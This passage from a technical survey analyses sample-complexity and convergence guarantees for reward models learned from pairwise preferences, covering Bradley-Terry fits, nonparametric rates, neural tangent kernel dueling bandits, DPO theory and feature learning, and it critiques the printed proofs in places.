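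With a cap on the reward, a maximiser exists, but the maximiser can lie at the cap. In Li and Yan's second counterexample, a1 and a2 win every comparison with a0, and both get the maximum fitted reward, although their true rewards differ by 2. The cap b0 in a theorem is therefore a choice about the reward class, since a high cap makes gamma tiny and a low one may exclude the true reward.

Training approaches the cap slowly because the gradient vanishes as a preference becomes certain. If gradient descent with small steps acts directly on one gap h that starts at zero, then h + exp(h) = t + 1 after training time t. The gap therefore reaches 5 at about t = 152 and 10 at about t = 22,000. Networks follow different curves, but their gradients vanish for the same reason, which is why early stopping can keep rewards moderate.

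The scale of the reward matters even if the ranking of responses doesn't change. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β), so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Training a reward model for too long increases the scale of its rewards, which weakens the penalty meant to keep the policy near the data.

### Keeping the scale under control

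Besides using early stopping or a cap, developers can penalise large gaps. Adding 0.005 times the squared gap to the loss of a pair with one label lowers the best-fitting gap from infinity to 3.4. With a penalty ten times weaker, it is 5.2. Label smoothing, which treats every label as wrong with some small probability, has a similar effect. At 5%, the best-fitting gap is 2.9. None of these methods adds information about the true gap. With smoothing at 5%, for example, a flexible model gives a gap of 2.9 both to a pair whose true gap is 3 and to one whose true gap is 10.

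Evidence is mixed on how much a loss should ease off once the model orders a pair correctly. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) compares the Bradley-Terry loss with an exponential one that keeps widening the reward gap on such pairs. Bradley-Terry did better on small problems, where overfitting is more likely, and the exponential loss did better on large or hard ones. A computed objective value ranks the solutions there, so no pairs are mislabeled. With human labels, a loss that pushes harder on every pair would also fit the mislabeled ones more strongly.

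## How much data does a deep network need if the reward is only assumed smooth?

The guarantees so far apply to a reward class fixed in advance, and most require that class to contain the true reward r₀. Nonparametric theory allows r₀ to be any sufficiently smooth function of its input. No network has to represent r₀ exactly, and the network can grow with the number of comparisons. Smoothness here is with respect to the input, such as a numerical representation of the prompt, whereas b1 and b2 bound derivatives with respect to the parameters.

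Assuming only that the reward is smooth gives a slower rate than assuming it is linear. For a linear reward with good coverage, the loss falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving it takes four times the data. Under smoothness alone, that factor depends on the input's dimension d and can be extremely large.

### Approximation error and sampling error

Let s be the Hölder smoothness of r₀, roughly its number of bounded derivatives. (The letter s stands for smoothness below, not for a prompt.) A simple estimator shows where the rate comes from. Cut the unit cube of inputs into cells of side w and fit a separate polynomial in each cell. Smoothness keeps the approximation error at about w^s, so its square is about w^(2s). There are w^(−d) cells, each with its own coefficients to learn, so label noise adds a squared error of about w^(−d)/n. Smaller cells lower the approximation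 error and raise the sampling error. The two balance at w = n^(−1/(d+2s)), where the squared error is about

n^(−2s/(d+2s)).

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method beats this rate in ordinary regression over all functions of smoothness s.

With d = 10, s = 2 and 170,000 comparisons, the best cells have side 0.42, which gives about 5,400 cells with 31 comparisons each. Ignoring constants, each part of the squared error is then about 0.03. In 4,096 dimensions, cutting every axis once gives about 10^1233 cells, nearly all of them empty, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

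The same trade-off applies to neural networks. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the excess expected loss of the MLE by the sum of an approximation term and a sampling term. The approximation term is the lowest excess loss that any network of the chosen size can reach. The sampling term is twice the largest difference, over all such networks, between the loss on the sample and the expected loss. The bound applies to the exact maximiser of the likelihood and does not establish whether gradient training finds it.

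### A short list of responses

Luo and colleagues allow links between rewards and choices other than the sigmoid. Their comparison function gives the probability of each label at a given reward gap. A label's probability must stay the same when the two responses are swapped and the label is reversed, a label favoring the worse response must become less likely as the gap grows, and the logarithm of the function must be strictly concave in the gap. The proof uses this concavity where the linear proof used the sigmoid's positive slope. The Bradley-Terry model meets these conditions, as do the Thurstone model, which has normal instead of logistic noise, and two models that allow ties.

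The responses form a fixed list of K options, and the reward of each option is a smooth function of the prompt. The K rewards for each prompt must sum to zero, which only sets the additive constant that comparisons cannot determine.

The data must also connect the options. The options form a graph in which the weight of each edge is the share of comparisons between its two ends. The theorem requires a positive lower bound on the second-smallest eigenvalue of this graph's Laplacian matrix, which is zero when the comparisons split the options into unconnected groups. For K options, the eigenvalue is at most 2/(K − 1). With ten options, it is 0.22 if people compare all pairs equally often, and 0.011 if they compare only neighbours in a chain, which makes the error bound 20 times larger. If one option appears in a single comparison, the bound never improves with more data, for the same reason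 as in the earlier four-response example. The proof also uses the same shares for every prompt, so the choice of pair must not depend on the prompt.

These conditions suit a system that picks from a short list of responses, but not one that writes free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token responses, which puts the eigenvalue below 10^(−46).

### The rate for the reward

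Let ε² be the squared reward error, summed over the options and averaged over prompts. Theorem 3.8 says that with high probability ε² is at most a constant times (log n)² n^(−s/(d+2s)), plus a smaller term for the confidence level. For the Bradley-Terry model, the constant contains one factor of 1/gamma. (The printed definition takes the smallest slope over gaps up to the largest single reward. With two options whose rewards sum to zero, the gap can be twice that.)

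The exponent is half of Stone's because two steps in the proof are loose. The first bounds the excess loss by the size of the approximation error, but the expected loss is flat at r₀, so a small reward error t raises it by only about t². The second controls the sampling error over the whole class at once, although only networks near the minimum matter. Tightening both steps would double the exponent for a network of the same size.

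### Why clear preferences help

If the greedy policy picks the wrong option for a prompt, that option's learned reward is at least as high as the best option's. The true gap between the two options is therefore at most the sum of the absolute errors in their learned rewards, which is at most √2 times the length of the prompt's error vector. Averaging over prompts shows that the regret, which is the average loss of true reward, is at most √2 ε, with no further condition.

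Now suppose the best option's reward always exceeds every other option's by at least 1. Small errors can no longer change the choice, so the regret bound improves even though the network learns the reward no faster. A prompt contributes to the regret only if √2 times its error length is at least 1, and a number that is at least 1 is no larger than its square. The regret is therefore at most 2ε². With ε = 0.1, the bound falls from 0.14 to 0.02.

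The margin condition of Luo and colleagues covers the cases in between. For each competing option, the share of prompts on which the best option's win probability is within t of 1/2 must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). Near α = 0, this restricts almost nothing. If the win probability is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, then α = 0.5, and the best option wins less than 55% of the time on 10% of prompts. At α = 0.75, with the constant scaled to match, that share would be 0.1%. At α = 1, the condition removes only near-ties involving the best option, so labels can still be wrong, although the paper describes this as the noiseless case.

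Theorem 2.5 bounds the regret by a constant times (ε²)^(1/(3−2α)). The proof picks a threshold for the gap. Prompts below it are rare, by the margin condition, and lose little. Prompts above it lose something only if the reward error exceeds the threshold, which Markov's inequality makes rare too. (With three or more options, a near-tied prompt can still lose a lot if the policy picks a much worse third option. That also takes a large error, so Markov's inequality covers it.)

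The proof of Theorem 2.5 assumes the largest possible loss for every prompt with a large error, which makes the bound looser than necessary. At α = 0 its exponent is 1/3, whereas the bound √2 ε gives an exponent of 1/2 without any margin assumption. Theorem 2.5 improves on that bound only when α is above 0.5. Using each prompt's actual error instead raises the exponent to 1/(2 − α), as Audibert and Tsybakov showed for classification in 2007.

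Values of α above 0.5 are also hard to reach. Suppose there are two options, the reward gap between them has a bounded gradient, and prompts fill a connected region with no sparse areas. If each option is best for some prompts, the gap must cross zero on a surface between the two zones. The share of prompts within a distance t of that surface is roughly proportional to t, and their gaps are at most proportional to t, so α cannot exceed 0.5. A larger α requires prompts to be scarce where the best answer changes.

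Clear preferences also have a cost, because larger reward gaps raise the 1/gamma in the constant.

### Ten dimensions, then four thousand

Theorem 2.7 combines the two steps to give a regret bound of order n^(−s/((d+2s)(3−2α))), ignoring logarithms. For d = 10 and s = 2, this is n^(−1/(7(3−2α))). The table shows the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve the regret bound. The third column uses the sharper margin exponent, and the last column also uses Stone's rate for ε².

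| Margin parameter α | Theorem 2.7 | Sharper margin step | Sharper margin step and Stone's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2.1 million | 16,384 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 16,384 | 1,448 | 38 |
| near 1 | 128 | 128 | 11 |

Much of the large figure in the top row therefore comes from the proof. The rest is data that is really needed when the reward is assumed only to have two bounded derivatives in ten dimensions.

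In high dimensions, these repairs are not enough. For a hidden state with d = 4,096 and s = 2, halving the bound of Theorem 2.7 requires about 10^617 times as much data as α approaches 1, and about 10^1851 times as much as α approaches 0. Even with both repairs and α near 1, the factor is above 10^308. The exponent depends only on the ratio d/s, so matching the ten-dimensional rate would require about 819 bounded derivatives. The theorem's constant, which contains d^(⌊s⌋+1), would then have nearly 3,000 digits.

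The constants matter in ten dimensions too. For 170,000 comparisons, Theorem 3.9 prescribes a network about a million units wide and 140,000 layers deep, with about 10^17 weights. The bound on ε² contains the factor (⌊s⌋+1)⁴ d^(⌊s⌋+1) (log n)² n^(−1/7), which is about 2 million at this sample size and drops below 1 only at around 10^65 comparisons. The theorem therefore describes how error eventually shrinks but gives no usable error bound for an existing dataset.

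### The simulations

Luo and colleagues tested far smaller networks. Each prompt was a random point in a ten-dimensional cube and had two options, with rewards r and −r. The reward r was 2 sin(4z), where z is a randomly weighted sum of the sines of the ten coordinates. Each network trained on 16,384 comparisons, with 8,192 more for validation and 16,384 for testing.

One experiment varied network width from 4 to 4,096 and depth from 3 to 13, with 50 repetitions of each configuration. As networks grew, regret fell and then rose, as expected from the trade-off between approximation and sampling. Regret was close to its minimum across a wide range of sizes, so developers may not need to know s to pick a good network. Two other reward functions gave the same pattern.

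The other experiment fixed the depth at 4 and the width at 64, and made some of the training and validation labels ambiguous. The simulation replaced the true win probability with a random one between 40% and 60% for a share of the pairs, which ranged from 10% to 80%. As that share rose, regret on clean test data increased and varied more between runs. Some increase in regret was inevitable, because at 80% only about 3,300 of the training labels still carried information about the reward.

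This supports filtering out ambiguous labels, but it doesn't test the margin condition, because the true rewards and margins stayed the same. By the argument above, α is generally 0.5 for this reward at every noise level. Neither experiment varied the number of comparisons, so neither tests the predicted rate.

### One network for all responses

In practice, reward models score text they have never seen, and their training data usually has one comparison per pair of responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with public chatbot rankings, where 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models, more than 26,000 for each model. Estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N random comparisons. Preference datasets have only about N/2 comparisons for N responses, so the scores can be learned only if similar responses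 have similar rewards.

Sun and colleagues therefore assume a known embedding, which maps each prompt and response to a point in the d-dimensional unit cube, and a true reward that is a smooth function of that point. These assumptions remove the finite list, and the rate depends on d. A single ReLU network scores each response in a pair separately. If it took both embeddings together, its input would have dimension 2d and it would not give each response its own score. The network must be sparse, with all weights between −1 and 1. Training need not reach the exact minimum, as long as the remaining gap is at most about the size of the bound.

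The paper requires win probabilities near 0% or 100% to be rare in the data. The probability that a pair's less likely choice has a chance below t must be at most C t^a, for a constant C and an exponent a between 0 and 1. The paper calls this exponent α, but it is unrelated to the margin parameter. This condition can hold together with the margin condition, which makes win probabilities near 50% rare, for instance if every win probability is between 60% and 90%.

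The result bounds the average KL divergence between true and predicted choice probabilities, with a cap on the log ratio so that one overconfident prediction cannot make it infinite. Up to the network's depth and logarithms, it falls like

n^(−(1+a)s/((1+a)s+d)).

With input dimension d = 10 and smoothness s = 2, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data if a = 0 and about 11 times as much if a = 1. At a = 1 the exponent equals Stone's, so this analysis avoids the slack in Theorem 3.8.

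The condition always holds with the best exponent, a = 1, because the paper's definition of smoothness also caps the reward at some Q. The less likely choice therefore has a probability of at least 1/(1 + exp(2Q)), which gives C = 1 + exp(2Q). This constant is 8.4 for Q = 1 and about 22,000 for Q = 5. It multiplies the approximation error, so extreme pairs lead to a large constant instead of a slower rate.

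A corollary converts errors in probabilities into errors in reward gaps. The conversion factor is about 5.7 for a pair on which people split evenly and 201 for a pair they judge the same way 99% of the time. The same proof also works with the probability of the unlikely choice, which reduces 201 to about 20. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should involve responses with fairly similar rewards.

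Their experiments seem to point the other way. An existing reward model played the annotator and scored ten responses to each prompt. Reward models trained on the two middle-ranked responses often failed to improve the selection of new responses. Training on the best and worst responses worked much better. Comparing responses to different prompts, which widens the typical gap, also helped, most of all when responses to the same prompt were alike. (If the model holds across prompts, such comparisons also fix the reward level that same-prompt comparisons leave free.)

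The conflict arises from the test, which picked the highest-scoring of 500 responses. This requires ranking the responses correctly, but the differences between their rewards need not be accurate, and lopsided pairs give reliable information about order. A guarantee for best-of-500 selection may therefore call for different data than a guarantee for KL-penalised training, where the scale of the reward matters.

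### The same question for DPO

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO, which scores a response by a multiple of the log ratio between its probability under the policy and under the reference. They compute the score with a ReLU network with unrestricted weights, clip it to [−b0, b0], and define the policy from it. Turning such a score into a policy requires a sum over all possible responses, whereas a language model outputs its probabilities directly. The theorem therefore describes a reward model more closely than DPO as engineers run it.

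The two responses in a pair must be independent draws from the same distribution. The smoothness condition applies to a response's average log-odds of beating a random alternative, which under the Bradley-Terry model is its reward minus the prompt's average. The exponent s can be at most 1, so the theorem gains nothing from smoother rewards. With L and N for the network's depth and width, up to constants and a logarithmic adjustment, the excess expected loss is at most the sum of

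- an approximation term, C (LN)^(−4s/d),
- a term for violations of the Bradley-Terry model, which is zero when the model holds,
- a sampling term, 8 times the Rademacher complexity of the clipped networks plus 2 log(1 + exp(2 b0)) √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The paper gives no rate in n because it leaves the choice of depth and width to future work. A standard complexity bound for ReLU networks makes the sampling term about LN/√n. Balancing that against the approximation term gives a rate of n^(−2s/(d+4s)). At that rate, with s = 1, halving the excess loss would take 128 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 10^617 times as much in 4,096 dimensions.

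Wills and colleagues also use excess loss to bound accuracy, which is how often the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. Accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points. They stress that this accuracy does not measure the quality of what the policy writes, because both responses can become less likely even when their ratio shifts toward the preferred one.

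### Structure that could rescue the rate

The curse of dimensionality applies to the hardest smooth functions on the full cube, and real rewards may be easier. For example, the embeddings may lie near a surface of much lower dimension q. Then only the cells that touch the surface matter, and there are about w^(−q) of them, so q replaces d in the rate. With q = 10, the table above would apply even to embeddings with 4,096 coordinates. But q has to be very small, because at q = 50 the most favourable entry in the table rises from 11 to about 11,600.

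The reward may also be a composition of simple steps. For example, people may judge an answer by a few qualities, such as accuracy and tone, each of which depends on a few features. Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that deep ReLU networks can exploit this structure in regression. The exponent in the rate then depends on the smoothness of each step and the number of variables that enter it, but not on d. The simulated reward of Luo and colleagues has this form. It takes sines of single coordinates, adds them up with weights and takes another sine, so each nonlinear step has only one variable. Good performance on this reward therefore does not show that a network can learn an arbitrary smooth reward in ten dimensions.

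*Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves that low intrinsic dimension helps in a related problem, estimating the value of one policy from data that another policy generated. The error bound depends on the intrinsic dimension of the states and actions and on a coverage factor. Much like the coefficient of Zhan and colleagues, this factor measures the mismatch between the two policies only through functions in the class.

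The three preference results above, by Luo and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Wills and colleagues, do not prove such a rate, because their bounds all use the full dimension d. Extending them looks feasible, since Luo and colleagues and Wills and colleagues take their approximation steps from papers on data of low intrinsic dimension, and d affects the sampling error mainly through the size of the network. *Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks* (2023) studies the same problem as Ji and colleagues, but with preference data, so it may already contain such a result.

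Even if a rate in q were proven, it would hold only on the surface where the compared responses lie. If policy training moves responses off that surface, the comparisons no longer determine what the network predicts for them, although smoothness still limits how fast the true reward can change.

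## Do the guarantees hold for networks trained by gradient descent?

Most of the bounds so far apply to the exact maximiser of the likelihood. Engineers run gradient descent for a limited number of steps, and it may not reach that maximiser when the loss is nonconvex. The guarantee for general reward classes still holds if the average loss is slightly above the minimum, but one must still prove that gradient descent gets that close.

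Training can fail in the two-weight example, where the reward difference is θ₁θ₂ and its true value is −1. If gradient descent starts with two equal weights, they stay equal, so their product can never become negative. Both weights shrink to zero, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is still 0.11 above its minimum. A random start almost never has exactly equal weights, but starting with nearly equal weights slows training down. For larger networks, proofs exist mainly for special cases, and the most developed case is that of extremely wide networks.

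### The linear baseline

For a linear reward, the guarantees still hold when the weights are trained by gradient descent. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies projected gradient descent, which returns the weights to their ball after every step. Theorem 5.1 bounds the squared distance to the MLE after t steps, measured through Σ, by a constant times (1 − 1/n)^t. The proof uses the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length of the gradient is at least proportional to the excess loss. This condition rules out the stalling above the minimum that occurs at the origin in the two-weight example.

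With 170,000 comparisons, halving the squared distance at this rate takes about 118,000 steps. Well-spread data allow a better rate. By the standard argument for strongly convex functions, each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − 4 gamma/q, where q is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. With b0 = 1 and q = 1,000, halving takes about 1,650 steps for any n.

Nika and colleagues also prove geometric convergence for DPO with log-linear policies, at the rate (1 − β/n)^t, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, DPO needs ten times as many steps as training the reward model for the same reduction. They note that if the policy is not log-linear, the DPO loss may lack the smoothness their proof requires.

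### Why a very wide network behaves like a linear model

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai et al., 2024) proves a guarantee for a neural reward without requiring training to reach the global minimum. In each of n rounds, the learner sees K candidate responses, picks two and observes which one a person prefers. It fits a ReLU network with m units per hidden layer to all comparisons so far.

The proof uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. The kernel of two inputs is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at those inputs, divided by m. In a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so the network behaves like a linear model whose features are its gradients at initialization.

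Let θ_init be the random initial weights. The network starts as two identical halves whose outputs cancel, so every reward is zero at first. The training loss is the total log loss divided by m, plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_init‖². With all rewards at zero, each comparison contributes log 2, so the loss starts at n log 2/m. If training never raises the loss, the penalty stays below this amount, and therefore

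‖θ − θ_init‖ ≤ √(2 log 2 · n/(λm)).

With λ = 1, m = 10,000 and 100 comparisons, the weights can move by at most 0.12 in total, while the initial weights of a single hidden layer have a length of about 141.

This small movement can still change the rewards a lot, because the gradient of the reward has a length of order √m, here about 100. The product of the two lengths doesn't depend on m, so a wider network can learn just as much while its weights move less. (The printed definition of the network lacks a factor √m that its gradient needs to be this long. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, include the factor in the method that this one extends.)

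The gradient barely changes over such a short distance, so the reward stays close to the inner product of its initial gradient with θ − θ_init. At fixed n, the gap shrinks like m^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. This argument doesn't need second derivatives, so it covers ReLU networks.

The linear proof also assumes that the true reward is linear in the features. This assumption can hold on a finite set of inputs, here the nK candidates. The NTK matrix contains the kernel value for every pair of candidates. If it is non-singular and the network is wide enough, some weight vector in the linearised model reproduces the true rewards of all candidates exactly.

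The rest of the proof follows the linear one, with differences of initial gradients in place of feature differences. That proof uses the MLE only as a point where the gradient of the loss is zero, so the argument also holds for any other stationary point whose loss is no higher than at initialization.

### The confidence bound

The guarantee requires the following conditions:

- True rewards lie between −1 and 1, which gives gamma = 0.105 for the sigmoid.
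- The smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix is positive.
- The weights that reproduce the true rewards lie within B/√m of θ_init.
- The width m exceeds a polynomial in n, K, the depth and the inverses of gamma, λ and the smallest eigenvalue.

Zhou and colleagues consider the eigenvalue condition mild because it holds whenever no two input vectors are parallel. It fails if the same response to the same prompt appears twice, but an analyst can avoid this by counting each candidate once.

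The bound B is more restrictive. For any set of true rewards, there are weights that fit them, but if the rewards are erratic, those weights are far from their initial values. If B grows like √n, the regret bound below grows at least as fast as n and becomes useless. Assuming that B stays bounded thus has the same role as the smoothness assumption in the nonparametric results. This assumption holds, for example, when the true reward has a bounded norm in the function space that the NTK generates.

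For two responses, let x be the difference between their initial gradients, divided by √m. Let V be the sum of the outer products of x with itself over all past comparisons, plus (λ/gamma)I. Theorem 1 says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted reward difference is at most

[ (1/gamma) √(D + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(λ/gamma) + 1 ] ‖V^(−1/2) x‖,

plus a linearisation error that shrinks as the network widens. The norm again measures how poorly the data determine this difference. The number of parameters p, which entered the linear bound, has given way to the effective dimension D.

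The effective dimension is D = log det(I + (gamma/λ)H), where H is the sum of the outer products of x over all pairs of candidates in all rounds. Each eigenvalue e of H adds log(1 + gamma e/λ) to D, so directions in which the candidates hardly differ add almost nothing, however many weights the network has.

Suppose there are two candidates per round, n = 10,000, λ = 1 and every x has length 1. If these vectors spread evenly over 10 directions, each eigenvalue is 1,000 and D is about 47. If every x points in a new direction, D is about 1,000 and grows in proportion to n.

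The printed proof has a gap. It uses gamma as a lower bound on the sigmoid's slope at points between the true and learned reward differences. But the assumption bounds only the true rewards, and the learned rewards can be larger. Closing the gap requires bounding the learned rewards too, or using a smaller gamma.

### From confidence to regret

Both algorithms of Verma and colleagues first pick the response with the highest estimated reward. One then adds a bonus to each candidate's estimated reward, proportional to the uncertainty in the difference between that candidate's reward and the first response's, and picks the candidate with the highest total. The other, Thompson sampling, draws a random reward for each candidate from a normal distribution with matching uncertainty.

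The regret in a round is the best candidate's reward minus the average reward of the two chosen responses. Up to logarithms, the total over n rounds is at most of order

(√D/gamma + B√(λ/gamma)) √(nD).

The average regret per round therefore goes to zero if B stays bounded and D grows more slowly than √n. In the example with 10 directions and B = 1, the theorem's constants give an upper bound of about 106,000 on the total regret over 10,000 rounds, although regret can never exceed 2 per round, or 20,000 in total. The theorem's bound falls to this trivial limit of 2 per round at about a million rounds.

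Whether D grows slowly enough depends on the inputs. Kassraie and Krause showed in 2022 that, for ReLU networks and inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions, a closely related quantity grows no faster than about n^((d−1)/d). This limit is too weak to make the regret bound useful when d is 2 or more. D can be much smaller if the candidates lie near a low-dimensional surface, which avoids the curse of dimensionality in the same way as before.

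### How wide the network has to be

Two of the width conditions of Verma and colleagues require the network width m to be of order n^14, partly because of a slip in an exponent. The linearisation error contains the distance from θ_init raised to the power 4/3. This distance is proportional to √(n/λ), so the error should contain (n/λ)^(2/3), but the paper has (n/λ)^(4/3). With the correct exponent, the same steps require a width of order n^10.

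*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) attributes the exponent 14 to the preference loss having no closed-form estimator. With squared loss, a linear fit has a closed form that limits the size of its weights. The paper bounds the weights by a different argument and lowers the requirement to n^6, for a method that measures uncertainty using only the last layer's gradients.

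| Width required, ignoring constants and logarithms | 100 comparisons | 170,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| n^14, as printed | 10^28 | 10^73 |
| n^10, with the exponent corrected | 10^20 | 10^52 |
| n^6, Oh and colleagues | 10^12 | 10^31 |

No one can build such networks, so these theorems describe a limit rather than any reward model in use. Real networks may linearise at far smaller widths, but this would have to be measured.

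Oh and colleagues also weight each comparison by the inverse of its estimated variance. In the leading term of their regret bound, the square root of the summed label variances replaces √n. This advantage shrinks as the learner improves, because a learner with low regret mostly compares responses that are nearly tied for best, where the label variance is highest.

A complete guarantee must also bound the number of training steps. For numeric rewards and squared loss, Zhou and colleagues show that on the order of n × depth/λ gradient steps are enough, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the network's width. With n = 1,000 rounds, depth 2, λ = 1 and the remaining constants set to 1, this is about 44,000 steps each time the network is trained. The proof by Verma and colleagues doesn't bound the number of steps, because it assumes that training has reached a stationary point.

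### Experiments at width 50

Verma and colleagues tested their algorithms on artificial rewards with five-dimensional inputs and five candidates per round. The true reward was either 10(x·v)² or cos(3x·v), where x is the input and v a random vector. Simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. In 20 repetitions, both neural algorithms had lower regret than three linear methods, whose regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

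This is good evidence that a linear reward was the wrong model for these tasks, but the experiments are far from the theorem's conditions. The networks had two hidden layers of width 50, which is too narrow for even two rounds under any of the requirements in the table. Each retraining took 50 gradient steps. The penalty pulled the weights toward zero instead of toward their initial values, and the algorithm recomputed the gradient features as the network changed. The squared reward averages about 5.6 on these inputs, whereas the theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1.

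The networks could therefore learn new features, which is useful for both test rewards because they depend on a single direction v. The results don't show whether a network with fixed gradient features would have done as well.

### Choosing the prompt, and using the kernel directly

In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) let the learner choose the prompt too. Their algorithm, Neural-ADB, selects the prompt that has the most uncertain pair of responses. It then compares the response with the highest estimated reward to an optimistic alternative, and finally returns the greedy policy. The loss on the worst prompt falls as √(D/n), up to logarithmic factors, which improves on earlier methods by a factor of about √(D log n).

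The analysis builds on a theorem about how well the comparisons measure every direction. If the gradient differences span q directions, that theorem becomes informative only after about 8q² log(q/δ) comparisons, even when the data are spread evenly. One prompt with 100 responses can have q = 99, which means about 600,000 comparisons at δ = 0.05. With 120 comparisons for each of the 4,950 pairs, simple counting would work too. (The theorem's printed condition limits the average outer product from above, but its proof needs a limit from below.)

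If the network only imitates its kernel, developers could also use the kernel directly. For a kernel k on single responses, the matching kernel on pairs is

k(a1, b1) − k(a1, b0) − k(a0, b1) + k(a0, b0),

where (a1, a0) and (b1, b0) are two compared pairs. The best reward is then a weighted sum with one weight per comparison. The loss is convex in these weights, so gradient descent can find the minimum, and the width requirement disappears. But the kernel matrix for 170,000 comparisons has 29 billion entries. Zhou and colleagues describe a variant of their own method that amounts to this, and expect the full network to do better in practice because a fixed kernel does not capture everything that a network can represent.

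### What fixed features leave out

In the NTK regime, the features come from random initial weights and stay fixed. This is inefficient when the reward depends on a few directions that training could discover. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simplest such case, a single-index model. The input x has d independent standard normal coordinates, and the reward is g(v·x), where v is an unknown direction and g is an unknown polynomial that is bounded above. The labels are rewards with bounded noise, not comparisons.

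Higuchi and colleagues train a two-layer network in two stages. First, they keep the output weights fixed and train the direction of each neuron by stochastic gradient descent, using each sample once. A sample with label y gets weight exp(y/β₁), so high rewards count more. Then they freeze the directions and fit the output weights by ridge regression on new samples. This stage also weights samples exponentially, but with temperature β₂, which is also the temperature of the final policy.

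The number of samples needed to find v depends on g. Let k be the lowest positive degree that occurs when g is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. The average push toward v is proportional to the overlap with v to the power k − 1. A random direction in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d, so detecting the push takes about d^(k−1) samples, or about d when k is 1.

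Exponential weights can lower k. They change the training signal from y to y exp(y/β₁), which expands to y + y²/β₁ + … when β₁ is large, and the square of a polynomial can contain lower Hermite degrees than the polynomial itself. For example, g(u) = −u⁴ + 6u² − 3 is a pure Hermite polynomial of degree 4 with a maximum of 6. Its square contains a degree-2 Hermite term, so finding v takes about β₁²d samples instead of d³.

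A fixed kernel does worse than either, because it treats all directions alike and has to fit every polynomial of degree 4 in d variables. Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2021 that such kernels need at least about d^k samples to learn a polynomial of degree k when the inputs lie on a sphere.

| Method | Samples, ignoring constants and logarithms | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | d⁴ | 10^12 |
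| Gradient descent without weights | d³ | 10^9 |
| Gradient descent with exponential weights | d | 1,000 |

Theorem 4.3 shows that for any fixed β₁ above a threshold that does not depend on d, with high probability a constant fraction of the neurons align with v. Bringing each of these neurons to within ε of full overlap with v takes on the order of d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors and a power of β₁. If β₁ is too low, a few high-reward samples can dominate training before the neurons align with v. The analysis simplifies the training dynamics by tracking only the leading part of each update.

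The conclusion for the policy is less favourable. Higuchi and colleagues bound the difference in true reward between the learned policy and a target policy, which has its own temperature. One part of the bound grows with the difference between the two temperatures, another comes from restricting the policy to a bounded region, and the third is a learning error that grows as β₂ falls. If g has an ordinary quadratic peak, halving β₂ requires about 45 times as many samples to keep the sampling part of the learning error constant, even when coverage doesn't get worse.

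That figure applies when the observed labels set the weights. In a more practical variant, an earlier reward estimate sets them, and the number of samples needed then depends on how many directions the neurons and v span. With 10 directions, halving β₂ can require about 16,000 times as many samples. If a reward model isn't accurate enough for the temperature developers want, they may therefore get a better policy from a higher one.

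None of this transfers automatically to preference data. A comparison has only two possible labels, so every function of the label is linear, and weighting by the label cannot create a degree-2 signal. The sigmoid might create one, because it transforms the reward nonlinearly before the label is drawn. In the example above, the probability that a response beats a random opponent has a degree-2 part. Ordinary training might therefore find v from about d comparisons, but Higuchi and colleagues don't analyse this case.

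### Does fine-tuning stay close to linear?

Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, whose gradients already reflect what it has learned about text. Fixed features would then be less of a limitation, and the linear theory could apply if training stays near the pretrained weights.

In 2022, Malladi and colleagues extended NTK theory to pretrained models and tested it on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often followed kernel dynamics when a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same results include cases without linear behaviour. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) is more favourable and cites two papers as empirical support for linearising pretrained language models.

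Malladi and colleagues found kernel behaviour when models were prompted to predict words. Reward models with a linear scoring layer don't predict words, so they don't fit this setup. DPO is closer to it because it keeps the word probabilities. The experiments didn't involve preference data, so they don't directly establish kernel behaviour in either case.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues enforce linearity by penalising the distance from the pretrained weights with strength λ. For squared loss, they prove that this distance never exceeds 2GE/λ, where E is the initial error on the training data and G limits how fast the outputs change with the weights. Without the penalty, their bound grows in proportion to training time. In experiments with low-rank adapters, they report that the kernel's eigenvalues correlate strongly with fine-tuning performance when linearisation is accurate.

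A strong penalty achieves linearity partly by preventing learning. The outputs can change by at most G times the distance, so with G = 1 and λ = 10, training can remove no more than a fifth of the initial error. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that setting λ too high can hurt performance.

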